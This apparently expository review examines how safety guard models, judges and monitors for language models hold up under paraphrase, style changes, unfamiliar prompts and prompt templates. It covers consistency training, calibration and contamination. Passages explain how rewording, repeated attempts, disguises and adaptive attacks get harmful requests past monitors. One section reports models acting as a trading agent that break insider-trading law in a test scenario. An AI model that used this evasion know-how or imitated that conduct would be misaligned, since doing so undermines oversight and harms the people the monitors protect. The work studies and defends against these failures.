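Some published paraphrases change the meaning of the original. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" 0.90. The second sentence allows authorized people in, so a classifier could reasonably score it differently.

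A set of refusals that people wrote and checked gives firmer evidence. Llama Guard 3 8B scored these refusals as replies to a range of prompts, and each refusal's average safety score was above 0.95. But 14 of the 19 alternative refusals scored at least 0.79 lower than the standard refusal on at least one prompt. "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" averaged 0.976, but on its worst prompt it scored 0.988 lower than the standard refusal. A plain refusal is safe whatever the prompt, so these low scores are clear errors. The guard may have been reacting to a harmful prompt instead of the reply. Because these errors are false alarms, they don't show how often a paraphrase hides real harm.

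### Training a guard to give consistent scores

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all the paraphrases in a set the same score. The method needs no human labels because the target comes from the guard's own scores.

Suppose the guard gives five versions of a response scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The program first converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores that crowd together near 0 or 1. It then measures whether the scores trail off more to one side than the other, using the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃:

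skew = (Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).

In this example the quartiles are about −1.39, −0.41 and 2.20, so the skew is 0.45. A positive skew means the scores have a longer tail towards the safe end. The program treats the high scores as outliers and sets the target at a low percentile, such as the 25th, which is 0.20 here. With a negative skew it uses a high percentile, such as the 75th, and with little skew it uses one slightly below the middle, such as the 40th.

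Training then reduces the average distance between the scores and the target t:

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − t|.

It changes only a small number of added parameters, so a single graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory is enough.

The mean of the five scores is 0.51, so a target based on the mean would train the guard to rate this response safe, although it rated three of the five versions unsafe. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean, scores drifted upwards, and some guards no longer put any response in the confidently unsafe bin. Flip rates fell very low, but so did accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of responses with human safety labels. The training objective allows this because it rewards only agreement between the scores for different versions of a response. A guard could meet it perfectly by scoring every response 0.99, but it would then miss every unsafe response.

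Medical models that read images can fail in the same way. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) reports that the model with the lowest flip rate under paraphrase (1.5%) gave stable answers that made little use of the image in 98.5% of cases.

Choosing the target by skew makes the upward drift less likely, but the target can still be the wrong verdict. If a harmful response gets safety scores of 0.05, 0.30, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95, the skew is negative and the target is the 75th percentile, 0.93. The guard caught the harm under two of the five wordings, but training toward that target would teach it to miss the harm under all five.

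### Gains and exceptions

The table shows each guard before and after the training. The average flip rate is the mean of the rates in the three bins. The next two columns give flip rates with the responses split at the 0.5 threshold instead, and the last column gives accuracy on BeaverTails.

| Guard model | Average flip rate | Flips among responses rated unsafe | Flips among responses rated safe | Accuracy |
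|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.3% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
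| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

The average flip rate makes the gains look larger than they are because it weights every bin equally, although the bins differ greatly in size. Granite Guardian 8B's rate of 0.06% among confidently safe responses requires at least 1,500 responses in that bin, while some of the unsafe bins may have held a few dozen or fewer. With the split at 0.5, the flip rate among responses rated unsafe fell less in most models, and the rate among those rated safe rose in five of the six.

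Even the lower flip rate among responses rated unsafe may not mean that fewer verdicts flipped. If the counts are the smallest that fit the percentages, Llama Guard 1B flipped on 31 of 39 such responses before training and 32 of 87 after. In that case, the rate fell because the trained guard rated more responses unsafe. The true counts could be larger, and the paper doesn't give the figures needed to check.

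Accuracy rose by one to three percentage points in five of the six guards, so the training probably didn't just teach them to repeat one verdict. But ShieldGemma still got fewer than half of the two-label BeaverTails items right, and more consistent verdicts from such an inaccurate guard aren't very useful.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the guards on paraphrases in styles not used in training: mock-Shakespearean, legal, melodramatic and pirate speech. After training, the share of confidently unsafe responses whose verdict flipped fell in all six guards, for example from 84.9% to 27.3% in Llama Guard 1B. Among confidently safe responses, the share rose from 18.9% to 26.9% in Granite Guardian 8B and rose in both Llama Guard models. Before training, these styles had flipped between 6% and 49% of the confidently safe responses, whereas ordinary paraphrases had flipped less than 1%. A guard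 that looks stable on plain paraphrases may therefore raise many false alarms when a model writes in an unusual style.

### Consistency and calibration

Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts that a guard gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They group the verdicts by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

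where Bₘ is a group, n is the total number of verdicts, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A lower value is better.

Guard models tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Even the better models it tested had an average calibration error above 10%.

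Consistency training reduced the error from 28.3% to 18.5% in Llama Guard 1B and from 25.6% to 18.3% in Llama Guard 8B. Pinneri and Louizos describe the improvement as up to 40%, but the largest reduction for any guard was 35%, in Llama Guard 1B. ShieldGemma's error fell slightly but stayed above 42%. Granite Guardian had the best calibration before the training, but its error rose from 4.7% to 8.9% in the smaller model and from 8.7% to 12.7% in the larger one.

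They also propose the reverse, that better calibration makes a guard more consistent. Their evidence comes from temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a constant T. With T = 5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.64. This reduced ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate from 35.0% to 1.0%.

But temperature scaling can't stop any verdict from flipping, as the paper's appendix proves. Dividing the log-odds by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5, so every response and paraphrase keeps its label. The average fell because the scaling moved responses between bins. With T = 5, a response needs an original score of about 0.996 to remain confidently safe, so the ambiguous bin fills with responses that the guard had rated clearly safe and that rarely flip. To check whether a guard has become more stable, an operator should therefore count flips at the threshold the monitor uses.

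### Safety judges under changes of style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether a change of style hides harm from a safety judge, which can be a guard model or a general model with grading instructions. A language model rewrote 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who relabeled the responses without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. This is stronger evidence than Qwen's filter provides that the rewriting did not change the correct verdict. The story style had the largest effect on the judges' verdicts.

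| Judge | Recall: original | Recall: story | False alarms: original | False alarms: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, 13 billion | 88% | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 50% | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 98% | 88% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 96% | 98% | 12% | 18% |

The three judges that lost recall also raised fewer false alarms, so the story style seems to have made them less likely to flag responses, whether harmful or harmless. The sample is small, so WildGuard's loss of 10 percentage points represents only five responses. Bullet points changed recall by at most 2 percentage points.

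Llama Guard 3 8B held up well in the tests by Eiras and colleagues, but in *Guarding the Meaning* it changed its verdict on half of the responses rated confidently unsafe. The results are compatible because Eiras and colleagues tested one rewrite at a time and reported total errors, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out. Pinneri and Louizos, in *Guarding the Meaning*, counted a flip if any of several paraphrases changed the verdict.

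Dialect can also affect a classifier's verdict. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested text filters that screen requests to image generators. One filter rated harmless requests as more toxic when they used African American Vernacular English, while OpenAI's moderation tool missed harmful content in the same dialect.

Adding a phrase that resembles a refusal can change a model's safety verdict more than rewording does. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 general models which of two responses was safer. In one test, the second response was the first with an apology added at the start, so the right answer was a tie. Llama 3 8B chose the version with the apology 48 percentage points more often than the original, Llama 3 70B 66 points more often and GPT-4 Turbo 97. When the second response was instead a longer rewording with the same meaning, Llama 3 8B's preference was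 only 1 point, and no model's exceeded 25.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added framing to replies without changing the replies. Comments that affected only the tone reversed about 2% of the correct verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. Framing that also made new claims affected both models more. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard changed its verdicts no more often than when it judged the same text twice. Most of Llama Guard 4's errors recurred on repeated runs, so asking it several times would not have corrected them.

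Rewording the safety policy in a judge's prompt can also change its verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote the policy and had three annotators confirm that the new versions were equivalent. In four low-cost models, including GPT-5.4-mini, the rewrites changed up to 9.1 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases. A judge that ignored the policy would appear stable in this test, so as a control the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction.

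*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that none of four leading judges was reliable on every benchmark when the formatting, wording or length of the text changed.

A large test of agent guards found much smaller effects. These guards check each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending an email, against the user's request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, gave 19 guards 1,220 labelled actions and reworded the requests in six ways, including typing errors, a polite style and a human paraphrase. As a control, they also measured how often verdicts flipped when only the spacing changed.

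Averaged over the six rewordings, each general model changed its verdict at most 1.4 percentage points more often than it did with the spacing change. Several of these models were small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Among the four guards trained specifically to judge agents, the 7-billion-parameter ShieldAgent had the largest increase over the spacing change, 3.5 points. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss was the only model to lose recall under any rewording, by 1.3 points. Translating the request had larger effects. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili.

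This is good evidence that rewording a request in English rarely changes an agent guard's verdict. It is weaker evidence about paraphrases of the text that a guard judges, because the proposed actions stayed the same. The request may also have mattered little in this test, since Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on every action when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request.

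## Safety classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

A guard model also has to classify messages unlike any in its training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of the published prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, the smallest gap among the nine guard models with separate results for the two sets.

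Young concludes that benchmark scores are misleading and that operators should choose guards mainly by how well they generalise. The results support the first claim better than the second. The new prompts cover different subjects from the published ones, and the harm in them is usually less obvious. Because they aren't paraphrases, the gap in scores is not a flip rate.

The study is a single-author preprint, and some of its counts are wrong. The prompts listed by source add up to 1,545, not the stated 1,445. The counts by category add up to 1,445, with 800 harmful and 500 harmless published prompts, and 135 harmful and 10 harmless new ones. These counts also reproduce the overall accuracy of all ten guards, so they are probably correct.

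### How the mix of prompts affects the gap

Harmless prompts make up 38% of the published set but only 7% of the new one. A guard that never flagged anything would therefore score 38% on the published set and 7% on the new one, a gap of about 32 percentage points. More generally, if a guard flags a share r of the harmful prompts and passes a share s of the harmless ones in both sets, the gap is

(500/1300 − 10/145)(s − r) ≈ 0.32 (s − r).

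Llama Guard 3 8B passed 97.3% of all harmless prompts and flagged 21.8% of the harmful ones. The formula gives a gap of about 24 points, close to the 26.2 that Young reports. For Qwen3Guard, which passed 91.2% and flagged 82.0%, the formula gives a gap of only 3 points, compared with the reported 57.2.

Young doesn't report recall separately for the two sets, but the totals give a range. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. At most ten of those 49 were harmless, so it flagged between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful prompts, or 29% to 36%. The recall figures in the table come from the same calculation for each guard.

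| Guard model | Accuracy: published | Accuracy: new | Recall: published (about) | Recall: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82% | 43–50% |
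| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% | 29–36% |

Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 may have lost no recall, but Qwen3Guard lost more than 50 points and WildGuard lost at least about 40. Young puts the margin of error for the new set at about 8 points, so chance can't explain losses that large.

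A guard can have a small gap even if it can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. One that flagged half of all messages at random would have a recall of about 50% on both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2 did better than chance on the full test, flagging half of the harmful prompts and about a quarter of the harmless ones. But the new set had only ten harmless prompts, too few to show whether it still told the two kinds apart there. Young's suggestion that smaller guards may generalise better has the same problem. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught more harmful prompts than the 8-billion-parameter version, but it was right on only 64.1% of the harmless ones.

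Unreadable replies also affect Granite Guardian 3.2's results. It flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts, passed 12.5%, and gave no clear verdict on the other 38% or so. If an operator treated unreadable replies as "unsafe", recall would rise to 87.5%, but 34.3% of the harmless prompts would trigger false alarms.

In some of these replies, the guard answered the prompt instead of judging it. Young reports this in 11.1% of Granite Guardian 3.2's replies and 13.6% of Nemotron's, based on an automatic search for long conversational replies and a manual check of a sample. He warns that a guard could produce harmful text itself. A program that reads only the label wouldn't pass that text on to the user.

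### Harder prompts and different policies

The mix of prompts can't explain Qwen3Guard's loss of recall, but the difficulty of the new prompts might. Young reports error rates averaged over the ten guards. They ranged from 8.9% to 27.8% across the categories of JailbreakBench, a published set of mostly direct harmful requests. They were 54.8% and 56.9% on two published collections of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety measures), and ranged from 76.6% to 96.8% in the five new categories he lists.

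The guards did badly on many prompts that had been public for some time. Young counts 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guards got wrong. Only 145 prompts in the study were new, so at least 146 of the 291 came from published sets.

Fomin (2026) found a similar difference in *When Benchmarks Lie*, where Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. Llama Guard's low recall in Young's study probably has more to do with the kind of prompt than with whether the prompt was new.

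The correct label for a prompt also depends on the safety policy. Young reports near-perfect agreement between annotators on the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but the annotators' standard may differ from the one a guard learned. Some of his published examples concern ordinary safety information or refunds, and he appears to have counted them as prompts that a guard should refuse. A general safety guard has little reason to flag a refund request, even if a shop's chatbot might have good reason to refuse the refund.

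Qwen3Guard labels prompts safe, unsafe or controversial, where "controversial" means that the verdict depends on the context or the policy (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The report measures accuracy with F1, which combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Counting controversial prompts as unsafe rather than safe raised the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 from 76.0 to 91.4 on one benchmark but lowered it from 81.3 to 68.8 on another.

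Young doesn't say how he counted the label "controversial", and his description of the guard's output format mentions only "safe" and "unsafe". Prompts whose harm isn't obvious are the most likely to be labeled "controversial". If his program read that label as "safe" or couldn't read it, some of the 57.2-point gap comes from the scoring, and only the raw verdicts could show how much.

### Seven prompt templates

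Young also tested whether the guards depended on the wording and layout of their instructions. He put all 1,445 prompts into seven templates, six based on the formats of particular guards and one minimal and generic. The table gives the results for the five guards he tested, alongside their gaps between published and new prompts.

| Guard model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Spread | Gap on new prompts |
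|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 points | 57.2 points |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 points | 37.9 points |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 points | 9.9 points |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 points | 40.6 points |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 points | 38.6 points |

Young suggests that a guard that is stable across templates may generalise well, and he takes Qwen3Guard's small spread as a sign that it understands harm. His other results contradict this, because Qwen3Guard had the largest gap despite having the smallest spread. Unlike a new prompt, a new template changes only the text around the message.

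The small spreads show that Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian 3.3 keep nearly the same overall accuracy when the template changes, though their individual verdicts may be less stable. Some of the variation is due to chance, because the guards sampled their replies at a low temperature. Accuracy differed by up to 0.8 points between this test and the main one with what appear to be the same templates.

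ShieldGemma 2B's score depends on the prompt template. It scored 63.2% with its own template, 69.3% with one based on another guard, and 48.6% with the generic one. The spread in Nemotron's scores may partly reflect format failures, since 13% to 21% of its replies contained no readable verdict.

A general model prompted to act as a monitor can be much more sensitive to wording. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four versions of a zero-shot instruction for detecting attacks. For one kind of attack, recall ranged from 11% to 93%, while the false alarm rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. The wording seems to have changed how readily the model flagged anything, much as changing a detection threshold would.

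### Did the guards train on the published prompts?

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard and other guards may have done well on published prompts because those prompts were in their training data. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which describes two general models, counts paraphrases, translations and other derived samples as contamination, as well as exact copies. The models' developers searched their post-training data for questions from 30 benchmarks and found material matching 6.0% of the questions. They removed it, but their search shows how easily test questions can get into a large training set.

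Contamination is a plausible explanation for Young's results, but he didn't search any guard's training data, and he acknowledges that he can't prove it. *TRACE* (2026) lists Qwen3Guard's training data as in-house, so outsiders can't easily check it. The Qwen Team describes a set of more than 1.19 million examples, some written by people and some by language models. The team collected seed prompts for each category of harm and had language models write more like them. If the seeds resembled public benchmarks, the guard could have learned the benchmarks' style without seeing any test prompt.

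*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) found that contamination had only small effects on the scores of a compact guard. When test items that overlapped with the guard's training data were removed, the largest change across eleven checks was a fall in recall from 0.806 to 0.784, and some scores improved. The paper cautions that a score on a partly familiar test isn't an independent measure of generalisation. The result shows that overlap can exist without producing a gap like Young's, but it doesn't show that contamination was harmless in Qwen3Guard, because the compact guard could have caught many of the overlapping prompts without having trained on them.

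Fomin, of the security company Zenity, shows that a large gap can arise without contamination. He trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In the usual test, he held back a random fifth of the prompts, so the training data still included other prompts from the same datasets. In a stricter test, he held back each dataset in turn and trained on the rest.

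He measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model whose activity the classifier reads | Random prompts held back | Whole dataset held back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.996 | 0.912 |
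| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.999 | 0.920 |

Fomin suggests that the difference arose because the classifiers learned to recognise the datasets. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so recognising the source was often enough to give the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from Llama's activity 89.1% of the time. Memorisation of the test prompts can't explain the difference, because the classifiers had not trained on them in either case.

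Fomin also found a 12.5-point accuracy gap on five datasets that mixed attacks with harmless prompts, so single-label datasets don't fully explain the gap. He tried seven methods for reducing it, and none closed it. Removing the internal features that seemed most tied to particular datasets barely changed performance, so he doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

Results on a new dataset were also hard to predict from one model to another. The classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B's activity caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents, while the one based on Qwen 3.5 2B's caught none. These classifiers are much simpler than fine-tuned guards, so the gap may not be the same size in those guards. Fomin's experiment still offers an explanation for Young's results that doesn't depend on copied test prompts. A guard may learn what harmful prompts in public datasets tend to look like and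 miss harm that looks different.

Developers still compare new guards on such datasets. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) gives average F1 scores of 90.9 for a guard with 0.8 billion parameters and 92.1 for one with 4 billion, on the same seven prompt benchmarks that the Qwen Team used. Developers can use those scores to compare guards on familiar kinds of prompt, but an operator can't assume that a guard will perform similarly on other kinds.

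### Worse behaviour on a published prompt

Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, found that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 did worse on a published safety prompt than on rewordings of it. A model that had learned the right response to the published prompt should do better on that prompt than on a rewording. The prompt comes from a well-known 2023 test in which a model acting as a trading agent must decide whether to break insider trading law. They prepared 200 versions with the same basic dilemma, some close to the original in length and others much shorter or longer, and ran each one 100 times on every model.

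*Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* reports that Qwen 3 broke the law in about 31% of runs with the original prompt and about as often with versions of similar length. It rarely did so with much longer versions and almost never with much shorter ones. Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs with the original prompt and almost never with much shorter versions. With versions of similar length or longer, it did so less often than with the original, but the rates varied widely. These models are probably not small, since an earlier study by the same group, *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, used versions of them with 70 billion and 235 billion parameters.

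Henselmans and Libert suggest that exposure to the published prompt in training created a blind spot around it. In the earlier study, the group also considered that models might imitate the misconduct described in the original paper. But a guard's training data would normally pair a harmful prompt with the label "unsafe". Exposure to a published prompt could therefore improve a guard's verdict on it but make a general model behave worse.

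But the evidence for exposure is weak here too, because Claude Haiku 3 also behaved worst on the original prompt and versions of similar length, even though its training data should predate the prompt's publication. Selection could also explain the pattern, since a prompt that becomes known for producing misconduct may be unusually good at producing it, so most rewordings would produce less. The much shorter versions may also have lost details that put pressure on the agent.

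The report doesn't confirm Young's hypothesis about contamination, because it measures how general models behave in one scenario rather than how guard models classify prompts, and the effect runs in the opposite direction. It does support his warning that a model's result on a published prompt may not represent how it handles similar requests.

Its method would also suit Young's question better than his own comparison. A researcher could paraphrase the published prompts that a guard catches, have people confirm that each paraphrase is as harmful and as plain as the original, and count how many the guard still catches. A large drop in recall would suggest that the guard relied on the original wording, though Pinneri and Louizos found that matched paraphrases can flip a guard's verdict, which shows that guards can also be unstable for other reasons. To separate the effect of exposure to the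 published prompts from general instability, the researcher could run the same test on prompts published after the guard's training and compare the drops in recall.

A monitor that does well on new prompts may still fail against someone who adapts to it. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that a few-shot-prompted classifier stopped all the attacks they first tried on one dataset, but a later attack designed to defeat it succeeded 71% of the time.

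## Using a small model as a monitor

The harm an unstable monitor does to its operator depends on how rare harmful requests are and how often people try again. Suppose a small guard model screens a million requests, 1 in 1,000 of them harmful, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows what happens if rewording cuts the model's recall from 90% to 60%.

| | 90% recall | 60% recall |
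|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 900 | 600 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 400 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Total flags | 10,890 | 10,590 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 8.3% | 5.7% |

The number of misses quadruples, but the number of flags falls by less than 3%, so an operator who watches only the volume of flags probably won't notice. Reading a random 1% of the unflagged requests wouldn't help much either. The sample would be nearly 10,000 messages and would contain, on average, one missed harmful request at 90% recall and four at 60%. To detect the drop in recall, the operator has to test the monitor on messages already known to be harmful.

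Precision is low in both columns mainly because harmless requests are so common. If the false alarm rate were 0.1%, precision would be 47% at the higher recall and 38% at the lower. But raising the threshold to reduce false alarms usually lowers recall too.

### Repeated attempts

A user whose request is blocked can reword it and try again. Suppose a monitor has 95% recall and a user tries ten wordings of one harmful request. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one wording passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the monitor instead misses the same 5% of requests however the user words them, the chance stays at 5%.

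Real monitors miss some harmful requests under every wording and others under only a few. For example, a monitor might miss 4% of harmful requests every time and each of the rest under about 1% of wordings. Its recall is still 95%, but a user who tries ten random wordings would get at least one past it for about 14% of requests. A test with ten wordings per request estimates this share directly, as 100% minus the worst-case accuracy on harmful requests. A user who learns from each failed attempt will succeed more often than one who rewords at random.

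Failed attempts leave a record that the operator can act on. If the operator suspends an account after three flags and the monitor's misses are independent, an attacker has only a 14% chance of getting a request through before the suspension. But a harmless user who sends 100 messages has about an 8% chance of triggering at least three false alarms, so someone needs to check the flags before suspending the account. A determined attacker can also open another account.

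Disguising a prompt to get it past the monitor may also make the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a report from the AI developer Anthropic, applied two disguises of this kind to the GPQA Diamond science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Ordinary paraphrases usually reduce accuracy much less, so an attacker who gets past the monitor with one will usually get a more accurate answer.

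### Remedies for an unstable prompt

The best side-by-side evidence on remedies concerns prompt formats. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on eight models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each in ten formats. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples. The table shows three of the methods and counts only statistically significant reductions in spread.

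| Method | Models with a smaller spread | Accuracy | Extra computation per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher | Almost none |
| Averaging over several formats | 4 of 8 | Lower | One run per format |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher | None after training |

Batch calibration in its standard form is poorly suited to a monitor. It resembles the correction by Zhao and colleagues, but it estimates the model's bias from a batch of real inputs instead of an empty one. For each label, the program takes the log-probability for a message, subtracts that label's average over the batch, and picks the label with the highest result. With two labels, it therefore flags every message whose log-odds of being unsafe are above the batch average.

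Batch calibration works if about half the batch is harmful. If only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the average lies close to the score of a typical harmless message, and the monitor could flag about half of the harmless traffic. Seleznyov and colleagues tried a milder imbalance, with 90% of the items in one class, and batch calibration's performance dropped more than any other method's. An operator could instead calculate the averages once from a balanced set of labelled messages, though the study doesn't test this.

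Averaging over formats lowered accuracy because one bad format could distort the average. Majority voting limits that damage by giving each format one vote. It reduced the spread in 19 of 20 comparisons, but the researchers tried it only on two large models that were already fairly stable. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. On the same ten tasks, without voting, the spread was 16.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 19.0 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

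Voting also takes a lot of computation. An 8-billion-parameter monitor run with five wordings of the instruction uses about as much as one pass of a 40-billion-parameter model. Voting helps only if the monitor misses different messages under different wordings. If each wording has 80% recall and the misses are independent, a majority of five catches 94% of harmful messages, but if all five miss the same messages, recall stays at 80%. Rewording the instruction may not help much when a user's phrasing fools the monitor under every instruction.

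A less demanding step is to compare the probabilities of the permitted labels instead of letting the model write its answer freely. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across formats from 16 points to 1.5. As with constrained output, the prompt has to ask for the label as the next word.

### Training and altered examples

Fine-tuning takes more computation at the start but adds little or none per request. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct answer.

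The most reliable method for the smaller models was to train on many prompt templates but use only one in each batch. Compared with training on a single template per dataset, this raised the score under the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and from 0.308 to 0.449 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. When a batch contained every template for the same example, the templates produced conflicting updates for 57% to 64% of the parameters, and these updates partly cancelled out.

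The gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance across the methods. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, several of the multi-template methods lowered the worst score. Seleznyov and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on varied formats did little for stability, although their models had already learned to follow instructions and the changes affected only the layout. An operator can expect fine-tuning to improve accuracy, but should measure stability separately.

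Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested two more elaborate methods, one of which rewards a model for giving similar outputs under different prompts. These methods rarely beat the simple one, because their benefits didn't carry over to new tasks. This result is compatible with the gains Pinneri and Louizos got from consistency training, since a guard model does the same task in training and in use.

Few-shot prompting nearly matched fine-tuning for only one of the four models, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which averaged 0.660 with four solved examples and 0.673 after the best training. The other three did worse with examples than after training on a single template. All four started without any instruction training, so the advantage of fine-tuning may be smaller for the instruction-trained models that operators normally use. Adding four examples of 100 tokens each to every prompt would also triple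 a 200-token prompt, although software that stores the computation for the fixed part can avoid much of the extra computation.

The evidence for training a model against disturbances to its internal activity is weaker. This method searches for the largest disturbance that barely affects how well the model predicts the right response, then trains the model to respond well despite it. In the version of their paper published at the EMNLP 2025 conference, Fu and Barez report that it improves worst-case scores by 0.5 to 4 points. The 4-point gain comes from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on only 40 requests.

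Simpler methods did about as well as the new method in the small models. When Fu and Barez trained Llama 3 8B to respond to a paraphrase as it had to the original, the model's worst score was 3.1%, against 2.0% with the new method. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, adding ordinary paraphrases to the training data raised the worst score to 1.64%, against 1.59% with the new method. These scores are for open-ended responses, so it is unclear how much a classifier would gain.

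An operator who can't fine-tune a model can put altered examples in the prompt. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested this on fact-checking, where a model reads a claim with some evidence and decides whether the claim is true. They changed the numbers in true claims. Some changes made the claim false, while others only rounded a number or replaced it with a range. The examples in the prompt all showed claims that had become false. The table gives the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 without step-by-step reasoning.

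| Claim | No examples | Two ordinary examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, true | 84% | 80% | 79% |
| Made false: different number, in words | 59% | 50% | 74% |
| Made false: negative number | 43% | 37% | 76% |
| Made false: number hidden | 16% | 21% | 68% |
| Still true: number rounded | 74% | 73% | 59% |
| Still true: number replaced by a range | 62% | 67% | 44% |

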